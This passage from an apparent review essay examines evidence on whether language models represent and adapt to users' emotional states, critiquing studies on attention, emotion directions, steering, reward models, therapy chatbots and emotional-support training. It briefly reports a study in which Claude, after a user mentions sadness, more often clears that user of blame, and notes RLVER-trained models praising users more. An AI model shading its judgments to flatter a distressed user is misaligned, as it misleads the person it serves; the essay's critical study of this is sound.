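The researchers then had the model reply to the opening messages of 200 conversations and recorded where its attention went as it wrote. Only 5.8% went to the user's message, and most of the rest went to the instructions, the formatting and a marker at the start of the text. Within the message, each token related to the user's emotion received on average 1.89 times as much attention as each of the other tokens.

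This isn't strong evidence that the model was responding to the user's feelings. The unemotional tokens presumably include many words such as "the" and "my", which may get little attention in any text, so a fairer comparison would be with unemotional nouns, verbs and adjectives. The instructions also referred to the user's "emotional situation" and asked the model to rate how emotional it was, which directed the model to the emotion before it read the message.

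To compare the emotion in the message with the emotion in the reply, Bollepally and colleagues used a measure they call drift. For each emotion *e*, they computed a direction **d**<sub>*e*</sub> in much the same way as Anthropic did, by subtracting the average activations for all descriptions from the average for descriptions of *e*. Drift is the loss of similarity to this direction between the message and the reply:

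drift<sub>*e*</sub> = cos(**h**<sub>message</sub>, **d**<sub>*e*</sub>) − cos(**h**<sub>reply</sub>, **d**<sub>*e*</sub>)

The average cosine was 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies. Drift was positive in 77% of cases, and it was largest for anger:

| Kind of emotion | Average drift for each label |
|---|---|
| Anger | furious 0.269, angry 0.229 |
| Fear | afraid 0.140, terrified 0.135, anxious 0.086 |
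| Sadness and loneliness | devastated 0.166, sad 0.085, lonely 0.077 |
| Pleasant emotions | hopeful 0.017, grateful −0.070 |

### Is a calm reply to an angry user a failure?

These figures might seem to show that the model recognises anger and then loses track of it. As Bollepally and colleagues point out, however, a calmer reply may be exactly what an angry person needs. Suppose a user is furious because someone has dented their car door, and consider three possible replies:

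- "That's outrageous! I'd be screaming!"
- "What a rotten thing to come back to. Take photos before you ring the insurer."
- "Regular waxing protects a car's paintwork."

The outraged reply would probably have little drift, since its tone is as angry as the user's. The advice about photos and the tip about waxing would both have a lot of drift, although only the waxing tip fails to address how the user feels. Drift measures whether a reply mirrors the user's emotion, and a reply can respond to an emotion without mirroring it.

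The differences between emotions don't settle the question either. If a model ignored users' states and sent everyone the same warm, hopeful message, that message would be close to the "grateful" and "hopeful" directions and far from "furious". Drift would then be low for grateful users and high for furious ones, much as in the table.

For a more informative measure, the same study checked which of the ten directions each reply was closest to. It matched the user's labelled emotion in 36.5% of cases. If every user had received the same reply, the figure would have been exactly 10%, because each emotion accounted for a tenth of the messages. The replies therefore varied with the user's emotion, but some of this variation may only reflect what the message was about. A reply to a lorry driver who is bored in the evenings will probably mention being alone, whether or not the model represents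 the driver as lonely.

The labels are also a problem, because they describe the situation behind the whole conversation, which the opening message may not reveal. For example, the full text of one message labelled "furious" is "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." That message expresses no anger for a reply to lose. Measuring the drift in human listeners' replies, which are in the same collection of conversations, would be a useful check. If people move away from anger just as much, the model's drift doesn't indicate a fault.

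A model's activations can also carry information about the user's anger while the model writes a reply that isn't angry. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained probes to identify the user's emotion from the activations of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B as these models wrote their replies. The probes could detect the emotion for hundreds of tokens, and anger and fear remained detectable the longest. Only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages and 16% of Llama's were angry.

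This can be reconciled with Anthropic's failure to find a lasting record in at least two ways. The network might look up the user's emotion again at each token. Or the probes might be inferring it from the reply, since a reply full of apologies suggests an angry user. A text baseline trained on the replies would show how much this explains. Another language model assigned the labels, and some are unconvincing, such as "sadness" for the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

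Zhang and Zhong also instructed the models to be "very emotional". Qwen then answered 95% of sad messages in a sad tone, up from 56%. But it also answered so many other messages sadly that only 15% of its sad replies were to sad messages, down from 50%. The instruction made the replies more emotional but less responsive to what each user felt.

### What steering adds

Probe accuracy, attention and drift provide only correlational evidence. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 alter activations, but most target something other than the user's state.

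In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained a small network to shift a model's activations so that the model would name a chosen emotion when asked about a text, while keeping the rest of the text's meaning as intact as possible. For English texts, Llama-3.1-8B named the chosen emotion 9% of the time before the shift and 83% after it. For the two other models, the rate rose from about 10% to 91%. So the activations control which emotion the model names. It is less certain that the model normally relies on the same features, because the researchers trained the network to produce the chosen answer. Changing the emotion a model names also may not change how it treats a user.

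Other studies steer how empathic the reply sounds. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathic writing into three behaviors: acknowledging emotions, showing understanding and inviting the person to say more. For each behavior, they took 100 support forum replies that showed it and 100 that didn't, and computed the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Adding this difference vector raised the score for that behavior in all three open models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for inviting the person to say more rose from 0.15 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 2.

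The vectors had side effects. The vector for inviting the person to say more lowered Llama's score for acknowledging emotions by 0.225 points, possibly because questions replaced sympathy. The scores also depended on the judge. Applying the vector for showing understanding at double strength raised Mistral-7B's score by 1.36 points according to a specialised classifier, but by only 0.15 according to GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies 1.75 out of 2, which left little room for improvement. Ha and colleagues had no human raters to settle the disagreement.

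Other results are mixed. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports steering success rates from 61.7% to 94.4% in three small models, but the model with the highest rate broke down when steered away from empathy. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering shifted automated empathy scores only partially at most, even along directions that a probe can use to detect empathy.

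These results are causal evidence about what makes a reply sound empathic. They are weak evidence about whether models adapt to the user, because the vectors come from differences between replies, not between users. For example, *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) derives its vector by contrasting supportive replies with dismissive ones. Adding such a vector would give the confident John as much extra sympathy as the panicking one.

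A model may also not use these directions much when nobody is steering it. Ha and colleagues told their models to act as characters such as a cynic or a psychotherapist, and this often changed the empathy scores considerably. The three empathy vectors accounted for only about 3% of the resulting change in the activations (measured by squared size), so a model can evidently become more or less empathic through other internal changes.

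Adding a vector can show that a representation is enough to change a reply. To test whether a model depends on that representation with a real user, researchers would have to remove it. They could give Claude John's panicked message, remove the activity along "other speaker is panicked", and check whether the reassurance disappears while the statistics stay correct. Removing an equally large component in a random direction should leave the reassurance in place. Anthropic's greeting experiment comes closest to this test, but it adds an emotion to a message that has none, so it can't show how Claude uses an emotion already present in a message.

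## Do replies change when the user's state changes?

Researchers can test adaptation without access to a model's activations by changing the user's state, keeping the request the same and comparing the replies. Harry and colleagues set out to do this in their January 2026 study, in which they called language models "state-blind". They first built a dataset, Chameleon, to show how much people's states vary, and then tested chat models and reward models.

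### Three posts per person

Chameleon contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, written between 2006 and 2016. Each user contributed three posts, each from a different forum, such as one for people with depression or one about personal finance. A person's traits should be the same in all three posts, so differences between the posts should reflect changes in their state.

The researchers used two methods to turn a post into a psychological profile. One counted words from dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other had GPT-4o pick out revealing phrases. GPT-4o then used either set of results to fill in 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author, which produced 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and willingness to take risks.

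The researchers then computed the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in a score that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

It averaged 0.26 with the first method and 0.28 with the second. Harry and colleagues conclude that 72% to 74% of psychological variation is within the person, and they attribute it to state. But the formula can't separate state from measurement error, so the 74% includes both. Two of the researchers acknowledge in a follow-up, *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), that the figure was computed without removing measurement noise.

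### What pure noise would look like

The noise could account for nearly all of it. Suppose every score in Chameleon were a random number with a variance of 1. The average of three such numbers has a variance of 1/3, so users' averages would still differ from one another by luck. An estimate that treated all of this difference as trait would give

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

which is almost the reported value. The usual estimator for this kind of data subtracts the part due to luck and would give about zero. Harry and colleagues name a standard statistical model, but they also write that sampling error in the users' averages inflates their trait share. That is true of the uncorrected estimate and not of the usual one.

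The results fit the uncorrected estimate too. None of the 26 scores has an intraclass correlation below 0.25 with either method. If the estimates are uncorrected, a reported value *r* corresponds to a true value of (4*r* − 1) / (2 + *r*). The combined profiles' average then falls from 0.27 to 0.035, and the highest single value falls from 0.31 to 0.10.

Harry and colleagues think the inflation makes their claim conservative, because a smaller trait share leaves a larger share for state. But a trait share of 3.5% should be worrying, since by their own account studies of personality in everyday behaviour typically find 20% to 40%. If Chameleon's scores contain almost nothing stable about a person, the most likely reason is that they measure the person badly.

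The paper gives three arguments that the scores are not noise, of which the third is the strongest. The first is that the 26 values are very similar, whereas noise would scatter them. But with 1,667 users, noise would put nearly every uncorrected value between about 0.23 and 0.27, a tighter cluster than the one observed. The second is that both methods give similar values, but two sets of random numbers would also do that. The third is that all five predictions about how scores would differ by context held with both methods. For example, posts in a forum for suicidal people scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on achievement and security. The scores therefore contain some information about context, though some of it may be about the topic, since a post about savings will mention security whoever writes it.

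The two methods rarely agree about a particular post. The average correlation between their versions of the same score is 0.06, so if one rates a post as unusually anxious, the other is barely more likely than chance to do the same. Harry and colleagues point instead to the correlation between the two methods' 26-score profiles of each post, which averages 0.71. But some scores are high for nearly everyone and others are low, so the raw profiles of two different people would also correlate strongly. For example, their distressed user scores 4.50 for benevolence and 1.50 for gambling, and their conventional, supportive user scores 5.69 and 1.38. Correlating one method's profile of a post with the other method's profile of a different post would show how much of the 0.71 is specific to the individual post.

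The researchers also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two types and 50.7% in three. Assigning posts at random to six equally large types would give 97.2% and 55.6%, and unequal types would give lower figures.

People's states may still matter a lot. Chameleon doesn't show what percentage of the variation is within persons, but psychologists using other methods have found that this variation is large. John's two messages also need different replies, whatever the exact percentage.

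### Replying to a person or playing one

To test chat models, Harry and colleagues wrote a profile for each of the six types, including "Distressed-Vulnerable" and "Driven-Assertive". They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, once with each profile and once with none, which gave 2,667 replies. They then used a program to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. By comparing these lists, they measured how similar each model's replies to the same question were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

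| Model | Average similarity between replies |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.846 |

Adding any profile changed the reply, with an average distance of 0.206 from the reply without a profile. This distance varied only from 0.194 for the driven profile to 0.219 for the "Self-Actualized" one, and the differences between profiles narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The paper concludes that models detect that a profile is present but don't distinguish between profiles, so distressed and driven users receive essentially identical replies.

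The prompt in the paper's appendix undermines this conclusion because it has the model play the user. It instructs the model that it is a person with the characteristics in the profile and should "respond authentically as this person". With the distressed profile, Llama answers a question about military strength by worrying about what might happen and wondering whether it is overthinking. That is a reasonable impression of an anxious person, but it would be a poor reply to one. A model could be good at comforting anxious people and bad at impersonating them, or the reverse, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether models adapt to users.

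Even as a test of role-play, the experiment doesn't establish that the replies were the same. The *p*-value appears to compare how far each profile moved the reply from the baseline, and six replies can be equally far from the baseline while still differing from one another. The reported averages imply a similarity of about 0.82 between replies with different profiles, compared with 0.79 between replies with and without a profile. So switching profiles changed the reply nearly as much as adding one did. Interpreting either number also requires knowing how similar two replies to the same prompt are, because models vary their wording from run to run.

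The materials would still be a problem with a corrected prompt. The profiles state the user's psychology outright, mostly as questionnaire scores, so a model has nothing to infer. Seventy-seven of the questions come from opinion surveys, such as whether consumerism threatens our culture, and the other 50 are dilemmas, such as whether to tell someone they have food in their teeth. It isn't obvious that an anxious person should get a different answer about the teeth. A good teacher would recommend an analysis of variance to John in either state, so two well-adapted replies would share most of their content. A measure of overall meaning could score them as nearly identical even though only one began with reassurance.

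All three models date from 2024. Harry and colleagues suggest that Llama varied most because heavier preference training makes other models rigid, but the comparison can't show that because the three models also differ in maker and size.

### What the reward models reacted to

The test of reward models did present the profile as the user's. GPT-4o answered the 127 questions without seeing a profile. Three reward models then scored the same answers twice, first without a profile and then with a sentence saying the user had a certain profile. The table gives the change in score, in standard deviations.

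| Reward model | Distressed | Self-actualized | Nonconformist | Risk-seeking | Supportive | Driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.09 | −1.07 | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.89 | −1.16 | −0.90 | −1.11 |
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.77 | +0.71 | +0.61 | +0.58 | +0.31 |

Harry and colleagues emphasise that, for the distressed user, the same answer gains 0.76 with one reward model and loses 1.12 with another. They warn that a chat model might therefore learn to prioritise or neglect vulnerable people depending on which reward model its developers chose.

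Skywork takes off about the same number of points for every profile, including the driven and self-actualized ones, so it seems to be reacting simply to the presence of a long psychological description. ArmoRM adds points for every profile, and the amount varies more between them, but it adds no more for the distressed user than for the self-actualized one. Adding an equally long but irrelevant text about the user would show how much of the change is due to the psychological content.

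A uniform penalty may also do little harm in training. Suppose that a reward model's score has two separate parts:

score = quality of the reply to the question + adjustment for the user

Reinforcement learning depends mainly on how replies to the same prompt score relative to each other. Subtracting 1.12 from every reply's score whenever John is distressed doesn't change which one scores highest. Training would teach a model to neglect distressed users only if distress changed the ranking, for instance by making curt replies score highest. Harry and colleagues scored one answer per question, so they couldn't observe any ranking.

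The two-part score can still explain how training might produce state-blindness. If the same reply ranks first for both Johns, training does not push the chat model to write different ones. Harry and colleagues' standard for a fair reward model has this defect, because it requires a reply to get the same score whoever the user is. A reward model that met the standard perfectly would rank the same reply first for everyone. To teach adaptation, a reward model would have to rank the reassuring reply first for the panicking John and the brisk one first for the confident John, which is roughly what researchers attempt when they train with better rewards.

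### Replies that do change

Other studies have found changes in replies that a model wouldn't make if it ignored the user's state entirely. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that models soothe and endorse more when a user is venting than when the user wants advice. This is only partly evidence that models adapt to the user's state, because a user who asks for advice is also making a different request.

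*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the request the same and adding a remark such as "I've been feeling sad lately" earlier in the conversation. Models then judge whether the user behaved badly in a dispute. When the user had mentioned distress, the rate at which Claude switched from blaming the user to clearing them rose by 16 percentage points. The user's state caused the change, but feeling sad doesn't make someone less to blame, so adapting to the user would have meant giving the same verdict more gently.

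Models also seem to respond to some users more than others. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had judges score from 1 to 5 how well systems adapted to a user's traits. Systems that had to infer the trait from the conversation improved about 40% as much as systems that were told it. Even when systems were told the trait, scores rose by at most 0.35 points for introverted, emotionally stable or closed users. The paper suggests that models mostly mirror visible emotion and energy. It studied traits rather than temporary states, but a model that mirrors what is visible would probably also miss panic that a user doesn't show openly.

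*HEART* (2026) compares the strategies that people and models use in emotional-support conversations and finds that people vary theirs more. The gap between the most and the least used strategy was 60 percentage points for people, 71 for Llama, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude. *HEART* interprets this as a sign that people adapt more to the situation. That may be right, since adapting requires some variety, but someone who picked a strategy at random each time would have the smallest gap of all without adapting to anything.

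### Thirty minutes of therapy

Therapy is a harder test of whether replies fit the user, because a therapist has to choose a technique that suits the client as well as sound supportive. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or anxiety about presentations, each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot. The chatbot delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which people learn to identify and change unhelpful thoughts. A second model monitored the conversation and the time, and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

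Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent, and 30 of the 65 sessions reached that score. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

The chatbot did better than the therapists at general skills such as expressing empathy, validating feelings and collaborating. It was weaker at techniques specific to the treatment: identifying the client's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights, and fitting the intervention to the individual. Arthur Herbener, one of the researchers, told Dolan that such chatbots can follow the treatment protocol but may have trouble adapting to different people. Models' rated replies similarly sound supportive and follow a template. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided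 Affective Reasoning?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models were agreeable and unassertive whatever the context.

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, reports that the chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below therapists overall, but the result depended on which therapists it was compared with. It scored 0.08 below those in the six studies of high methodological quality, which wasn't a significant difference, and 0.52 above those in the five of medium quality. Most of the overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining, weaker studies.

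The raters knew that they were assessing an AI, and they used a scale designed for recordings, in which they could have heard tone of voice. The chatbot may have scored low for technique because it failed to detect what a student needed, or because it detected the need but carried out the technique clumsily. Each student had only one session, in one state, so the ratings don't show which was the cause. They do show that a chatbot can be warmer than therapists over a whole session but worse at the skills that require the most attention to the individual.

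### Telling newer models how the user feels

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in an experiment that could have settled part of the question. Before the conversation, each model received a short text with the user's readiness, flow and stability as percentages and an instruction to adapt. Readiness might be 18% for a depleted user and 86% for one at their peak.

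The researchers collected replies written with no information about the user, replies written with the correct percentages, and, as the important control, replies written with another state's percentages in an otherwise identical block. They repeated both the correct and the wrong version with explicit instructions on how to treat a user in that state. Human raters compared pairs of replies for a user in the correct state.

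For all four models, raters tended to prefer replies written when the model was given the user's correct state over replies written when it was given none, though only three of the eight comparisons clearly differed from chance. None clearly differed from chance when the alternative was a reply written with the wrong state. Giving a model the user's state may therefore improve its replies only because doing so also tells the model to be considerate. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues say they can't tell whether the information or the instruction is responsible without a further control, a block with the instruction to adapt but no numbers.

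They also caution that the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from the correct state. With about 30 pairs per model and comparison, a 50% preference has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so even a 65% preference for the correct state could have looked like chance. They would have needed about 200 pairs to detect a 60% preference reliably. They work for the company that developed the state signal, which if anything makes their report of an unresolved result more credible.

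The researchers supplied the user's state, so the experiment didn't test whether models can infer it. It also didn't measure whether a model's reply changes suitably as that state changes. The researchers say the full benchmark must add this measurement.

### When the user changes in mid-conversation

In longer conversations, a model also has to keep up with the user. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, tested 17 models in 3,400 conversations with simulated users. The leading models' subjective scores were statistically indistinguishable, but the models differed by up to a factor of nine in how well they tracked what the user was trying to do. A conversation can apparently be pleasant even when the model has a poor grasp of the user's aims. *TurnFlow* (2026) tested nine models with users whose intentions and constraints shift or conflict during the conversation, and the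 best model passed 59.59% of the tests. Both results are mainly about goals, which are easier to check than feelings.

In *EIBench* (2026), a language model plays the user, updates the user's emotional state and relationship with the assistant after every turn, and bases the score on the final state of both. The 15 models tested did well at offering support and building rapport, but they struggled to maintain boundaries when the user put pressure on them. This could be because the models are warm to everybody, which is a good default for support and rapport but a bad one for maintaining boundaries. It could also be because maintaining boundaries is simply harder.

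These scores depend on whether simulated users change as real people do. In Harry and Feng's experiments, a model playing a person from a fixed profile behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied far more. If a simulated John stays equally panicked whatever anyone says, a chat model has little to adapt to. *AttuneBench* (2026) avoids this problem by having real participants talk to a model and annotate each turn. Researchers then score other models separately on identifying the participant's emotional state and on choosing a reply the participant would prefer, which can show whether models that are better at one are also better at the other.

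### A better test

A test of adaptation needs a user whose state changes while everything else stays the same. Researchers could ask people with a statistics question to write it down once when they are anxious and again when they are at ease, reporting each time how they feel and what they would like from a reply. The researchers would then edit each pair of messages so that both contain the same question and facts. For example, if John writes in a panic that he has been working since lunch, his confident message would also say that he has been working since lunch, but that he is enjoying it.

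The messages should convey each state in several wordings, some of them understated, without naming it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) uses a simpler version of this design, adding an emotional sentence before an otherwise identical question. One extra version could mention that John's *flatmate* is panicking, which should not make the model reassure John.

Each model would answer every message several times, to show how much its replies vary by chance. Experienced teachers or counsellors would then judge how well each reply fits each John, without knowing who wrote it or which message it answered. The judges need to see every reply with *both* messages. In this invented example, they score fit out of 5:

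| | Judged for the panicking John | Judged for the confident John |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the panicking John | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Reply to the confident John | 3.0 | 4.5 |

For each John, one subtracts the score of the reply meant for the other and then averages the two differences:

adaptation = ½ [(4.5 − 3.0) + (4.5 − 2.5)] = 1.75

A model that ignores the user's state and always sends the warm reply would score 4.5 for the panicking John and 2.5 for the confident one in both rows. However well it writes, the rows don't differ, so its adaptation is zero.

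This method can count a paraphrase of the user's mood as adaptation. Models paraphrase the user in nearly every reply, and a reply that begins "I can hear how panicked you are" will look absurd next to the confident message even if the rest is the same standard advice. Giving both messages the same facts helps, but models can still paraphrase the mood. Judges could therefore also score the replies with the opening paraphrase removed. If adaptation then falls to zero, the model acknowledged John's state but didn't adapt the rest of its reply to it. Separate judges should check that the statistics are right in every version, because a reply that comforts John by leaving out the difficult part doesn't help him.

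Each reply needs several judges because they will sometimes disagree. In *PresenceBench*, agreement on which reply was better was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The people who wrote the messages should also rate the replies, since they know what they wanted. Human tutors should answer the same messages to show how much adaptation is achievable. If experienced tutors score only 0.3, the replies to the two Johns need to differ less than the example assumes.

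A test over several turns could compare two conversations in which John asks the same fourth question. He stays calm throughout one and becomes discouraged after his third message in the other. Scripting his messages keeps the conversations comparable, though some may follow awkwardly from the model's replies. A simulated John would respond more naturally, but then his requests would differ between the conversations as well as his mood.

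Finally, half of the trials should include an explicit statement of how John feels. A model that adapts its replies when given this statement, but not when it has only John's wording, has trouble inferring his state. A model that adapts in neither case, but can name his state correctly when asked, has trouble using what it infers, as many models did with Mary and the mouldy crisps.

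## How far can further training on text go?

The simplest way to fix a model that doesn't adapt to its users is to train it further. Developers can keep the network's design and change only the examples it imitates or the rewards it receives.

### Learning from human supporters

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced ESConv, a collection of 1,053 conversations in which one crowdworker described a problem and another tried to help. Supporters had to pass a training course, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Before writing a message, they chose one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion. The help-seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. That probably overstates the typical supporter's success, because the criteria for keeping a conversation included a drop of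 at least one point.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned small chat models on these conversations, meaning that they trained existing models further on the new examples. Their main version first predicts a strategy and then writes a message that follows it:

P(strategy, reply | conversation) = P(strategy | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, strategy)

People chatted with pairs of models and said whose support they preferred. The fine-tuned model won 73 of 100 comparisons with the original and lost 20. It also beat a version that picked strategies at random in ESConv's overall proportions, by 56 to 36, so the timing of the strategies mattered. But human supporters tended to ask questions early and make suggestions later, and the model's strategies followed nearly the same pattern. A model that had learned only this pattern would probably beat random choice too.

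*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies from 2020 to May 2024. Earlier researchers mostly built specialised models with explicit components for empathy or knowledge, often using the ESConv dataset. Later researchers increasingly adapted general-purpose chat models, which are more flexible but less predictable.

Imitation tends to reproduce the average reply because of what it optimises. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimise

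loss = −Σ log P(human reply | conversation)

Suppose 60% of supporters would reassure someone who writes a message like John's and 40% would ask a question. The loss is lowest when the model gives these replies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the program always picks the more likely reply, everyone who writes such a message gets reassurance. If it picks at random in those proportions, 40% get a question, but not necessarily the 40% who need one. The model can learn to tell those who need a question from those who need reassurance only if their messages differ and the human supporters responded to the difference. The loss also doesn't depend on whether a reply helped.

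Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, try to stop models from overusing a few strategies. They have a model answer each training conversation several times and count how often it picks the human supporter's strategy. If it does so at least once, they reward consistency; otherwise, they reward variety. The method improved strategy choice on two datasets, but it still treats one supporter's choice as correct, even if another strategy would have helped more.

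Imitation can also make a modern model worse. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on human replies from another collection of short conversations. Its score on EQ-Bench3, a test in which a language model judges responses to difficult social situations, fell from 60.1 to 38.2 out of 100. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's replies instead gave a score of 58.8. The researchers attribute the drop to the uneven quality of the human replies and the small range of situations in the training data.

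### Training with a simulated user

Reinforcement learning can reward a reply for its effect on the user. Researchers can't ask thousands of distressed people to talk to a half-trained model, so they use a simulated user, a language model playing a person in distress. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, train a chat model this way:

1. The simulator receives a profile with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. For John, the hidden intention might be to hear that he isn't stupid, although he asks only about t-tests.
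2. The simulated John sends a message, and the chat model replies without having seen the profile.
3. The simulator works out how the reply would make John feel, writes down its reasons and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100.
4. It writes John's next message to suit his new mood. A clumsy reply might lower the score from 40 to 30 and make him curt.
5. The conversation ends when John has reached his goal, when his score drops to 0 or after ten turns. The final score divided by 100 is the reward.
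6. The learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights to make conversations with high rewards more likely.

If the profiles differ enough, a model that finds out what each user wants will score higher than one that treats them all alike. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios covering eight kinds of goal.

The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average emotion score in new conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed. The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply, while versions without this step tended to settle on generic lines such as "I'm here for you".

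However, the same simulator supplied both the rewards and the test scores. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the trained model on EQ-Bench3, it scored 61.8, only 1.7 points above the original. The original model scored 61.6 when they ran it eight times and kept its best result. The two tests measure different things, but a broad improvement in understanding people should have shown up more clearly on both.

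Wang, Ma and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change by explicit reasoning from the profile and the conversation. But the only standard for these scores is another language model's judgment, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer against the correct one.

As training went on, the model praised users more and showed "deep empathy" more often, while advice stayed rare. The average effect of advice on the user's score rose from about −4 to above zero, which suggests that the model learned to time or phrase advice better. These are averages over all the simulated users, so they can't show whether the model praised some users less because they wanted practical help.

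### Rewarding the diagnosis as well as the comfort

PERM, the method that Wang, Zheng and colleagues propose, scores two links of the chain separately. The chat model first writes an analysis of the user's feelings and needs, then a reply. A judge, which is another language model, gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the analysis understands the user (*u*), whether the reply expresses that understanding well (*x*), and how the user would probably receive it (*c*). The reward combines them with a harmonic mean and subtracts a penalty for poor general quality, including repetition and flattery:

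reward = 3 / (1/*u* + 1/*x* + 1/*c*) − 0.5 × (1 − quality)

The harmonic mean makes it hard to compensate for a wrong analysis with a kind reply. If the model mistakes John's panic for sadness and gets 0.25 for understanding but 1 for the other two scores, the harmonic mean is 0.5, while an ordinary average would be 0.75.

| Qwen2.5-7B | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 |
| Trained with RLVER | 61.8 |
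| Trained with a general-purpose reward model | 62.3 |
| Trained with PERM, without the score for understanding | 62.3 |
| Trained with PERM | 66.6 |

Leaving out the score for understanding removed about two thirds of PERM's improvement. Without the quality penalty, the model became warmer but did worse on practical emotional intelligence.

The researchers also had 68 people compare replies to written situations. Participants judged PERM's replies more empathetic than the original model's in 62.5% of comparisons on familiar kinds of situation and 68.8% on EQ-Bench3. Against the general-purpose reward model, the figures were 50.0% and 66.7%. The margins of error were about 10 percentage points, so most of these results are unlikely to be due to chance. But because participants rated single replies, the results can't show whether PERM adapts its replies to each user.

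The judge has no access to what the user actually feels either. It reads the same message as the chat model, and its instructions treat missing hidden feelings, such as "fatigue under the surface calm", as a weakness. In the paper's example, a simulated user named Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The preferred reply calls such moments "a little bittersweet", and Emily is grateful because she is secretly exhausted. Some parents in her position are exhausted, but others are just enjoying the quiet. A judge that favors replies that assume hidden distress could train a model to attribute it to the confident John.

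### A different standard for each user

A reward that ranks the same reply first for everyone can't teach a model to adapt to its user, so in June 2026 researchers who had worked on PERM published a reward that changes with the user. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with records of people's long-term conversations with chat models. A language model inferred each person's character from these records and wrote new requests for support that the person might make.

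The judge writes criteria for a good reply to each user, then applies them. The criteria might favour a concrete plan for one user and patience for another. The chat model receives the user's request and notes on their past conversations. Most of this information concerns traits and history, so the method mainly teaches a model to distinguish between people rather than to recognise changes in one person's mood.

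The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on users with personality profiles that it hadn't met in training. Two language models scored the replies out of 5:

| Qwen3-8B | Judge used in training | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| PERM, same standard for everyone | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Separate criteria for each user | 4.34 | 3.32 |

According to the second judge, 0.40 of the 0.50-point improvement also came from training with the same standard for everyone. Personal criteria made more difference for a random selection of users, where PERM accounted for 0.25 of a 0.64-point improvement.

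In a more direct test of adaptation, Zheng and colleagues changed the notes that the trained model received. It scored 4.34 with the right user's notes, 4.20 with none and 3.47 with another user's. The model must therefore use the notes, but the right ones raised its score by only 0.14 points compared with no notes. The large drop with the wrong notes is harder to interpret, because a reply that mentions a sister the user doesn't have will score badly even if its strategy is right. A fairer test would swap only the notes about what kind of support each person likes. The study used no human raters and tested only single replies.

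### Interviewing simulated patients

The interviewer in a psychiatric intake has to find out what is wrong, so a comforting manner is not enough. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026), a team led by Google trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct these interviews by text. The simulated patients hold back important facts, such as an earlier treatment or thoughts of suicide, until the interviewer earns their trust or asks the right question.

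The simulator tracks two hidden states, the patient's mood (such as anxious, frustrated or apathetic) and how reliably the patient communicates (for example, by telling the truth, withholding or exaggerating). After each message from the interviewer, one call to a language model updates both states, and a second call writes the patient's answer. The answer to the same question can therefore be frank or evasive, depending on whether the patient feels respected.

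At the end, the interviewer submits possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Another language model scores the whole interview, and the reward is roughly

reward = 3*C* − *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub> − *E*

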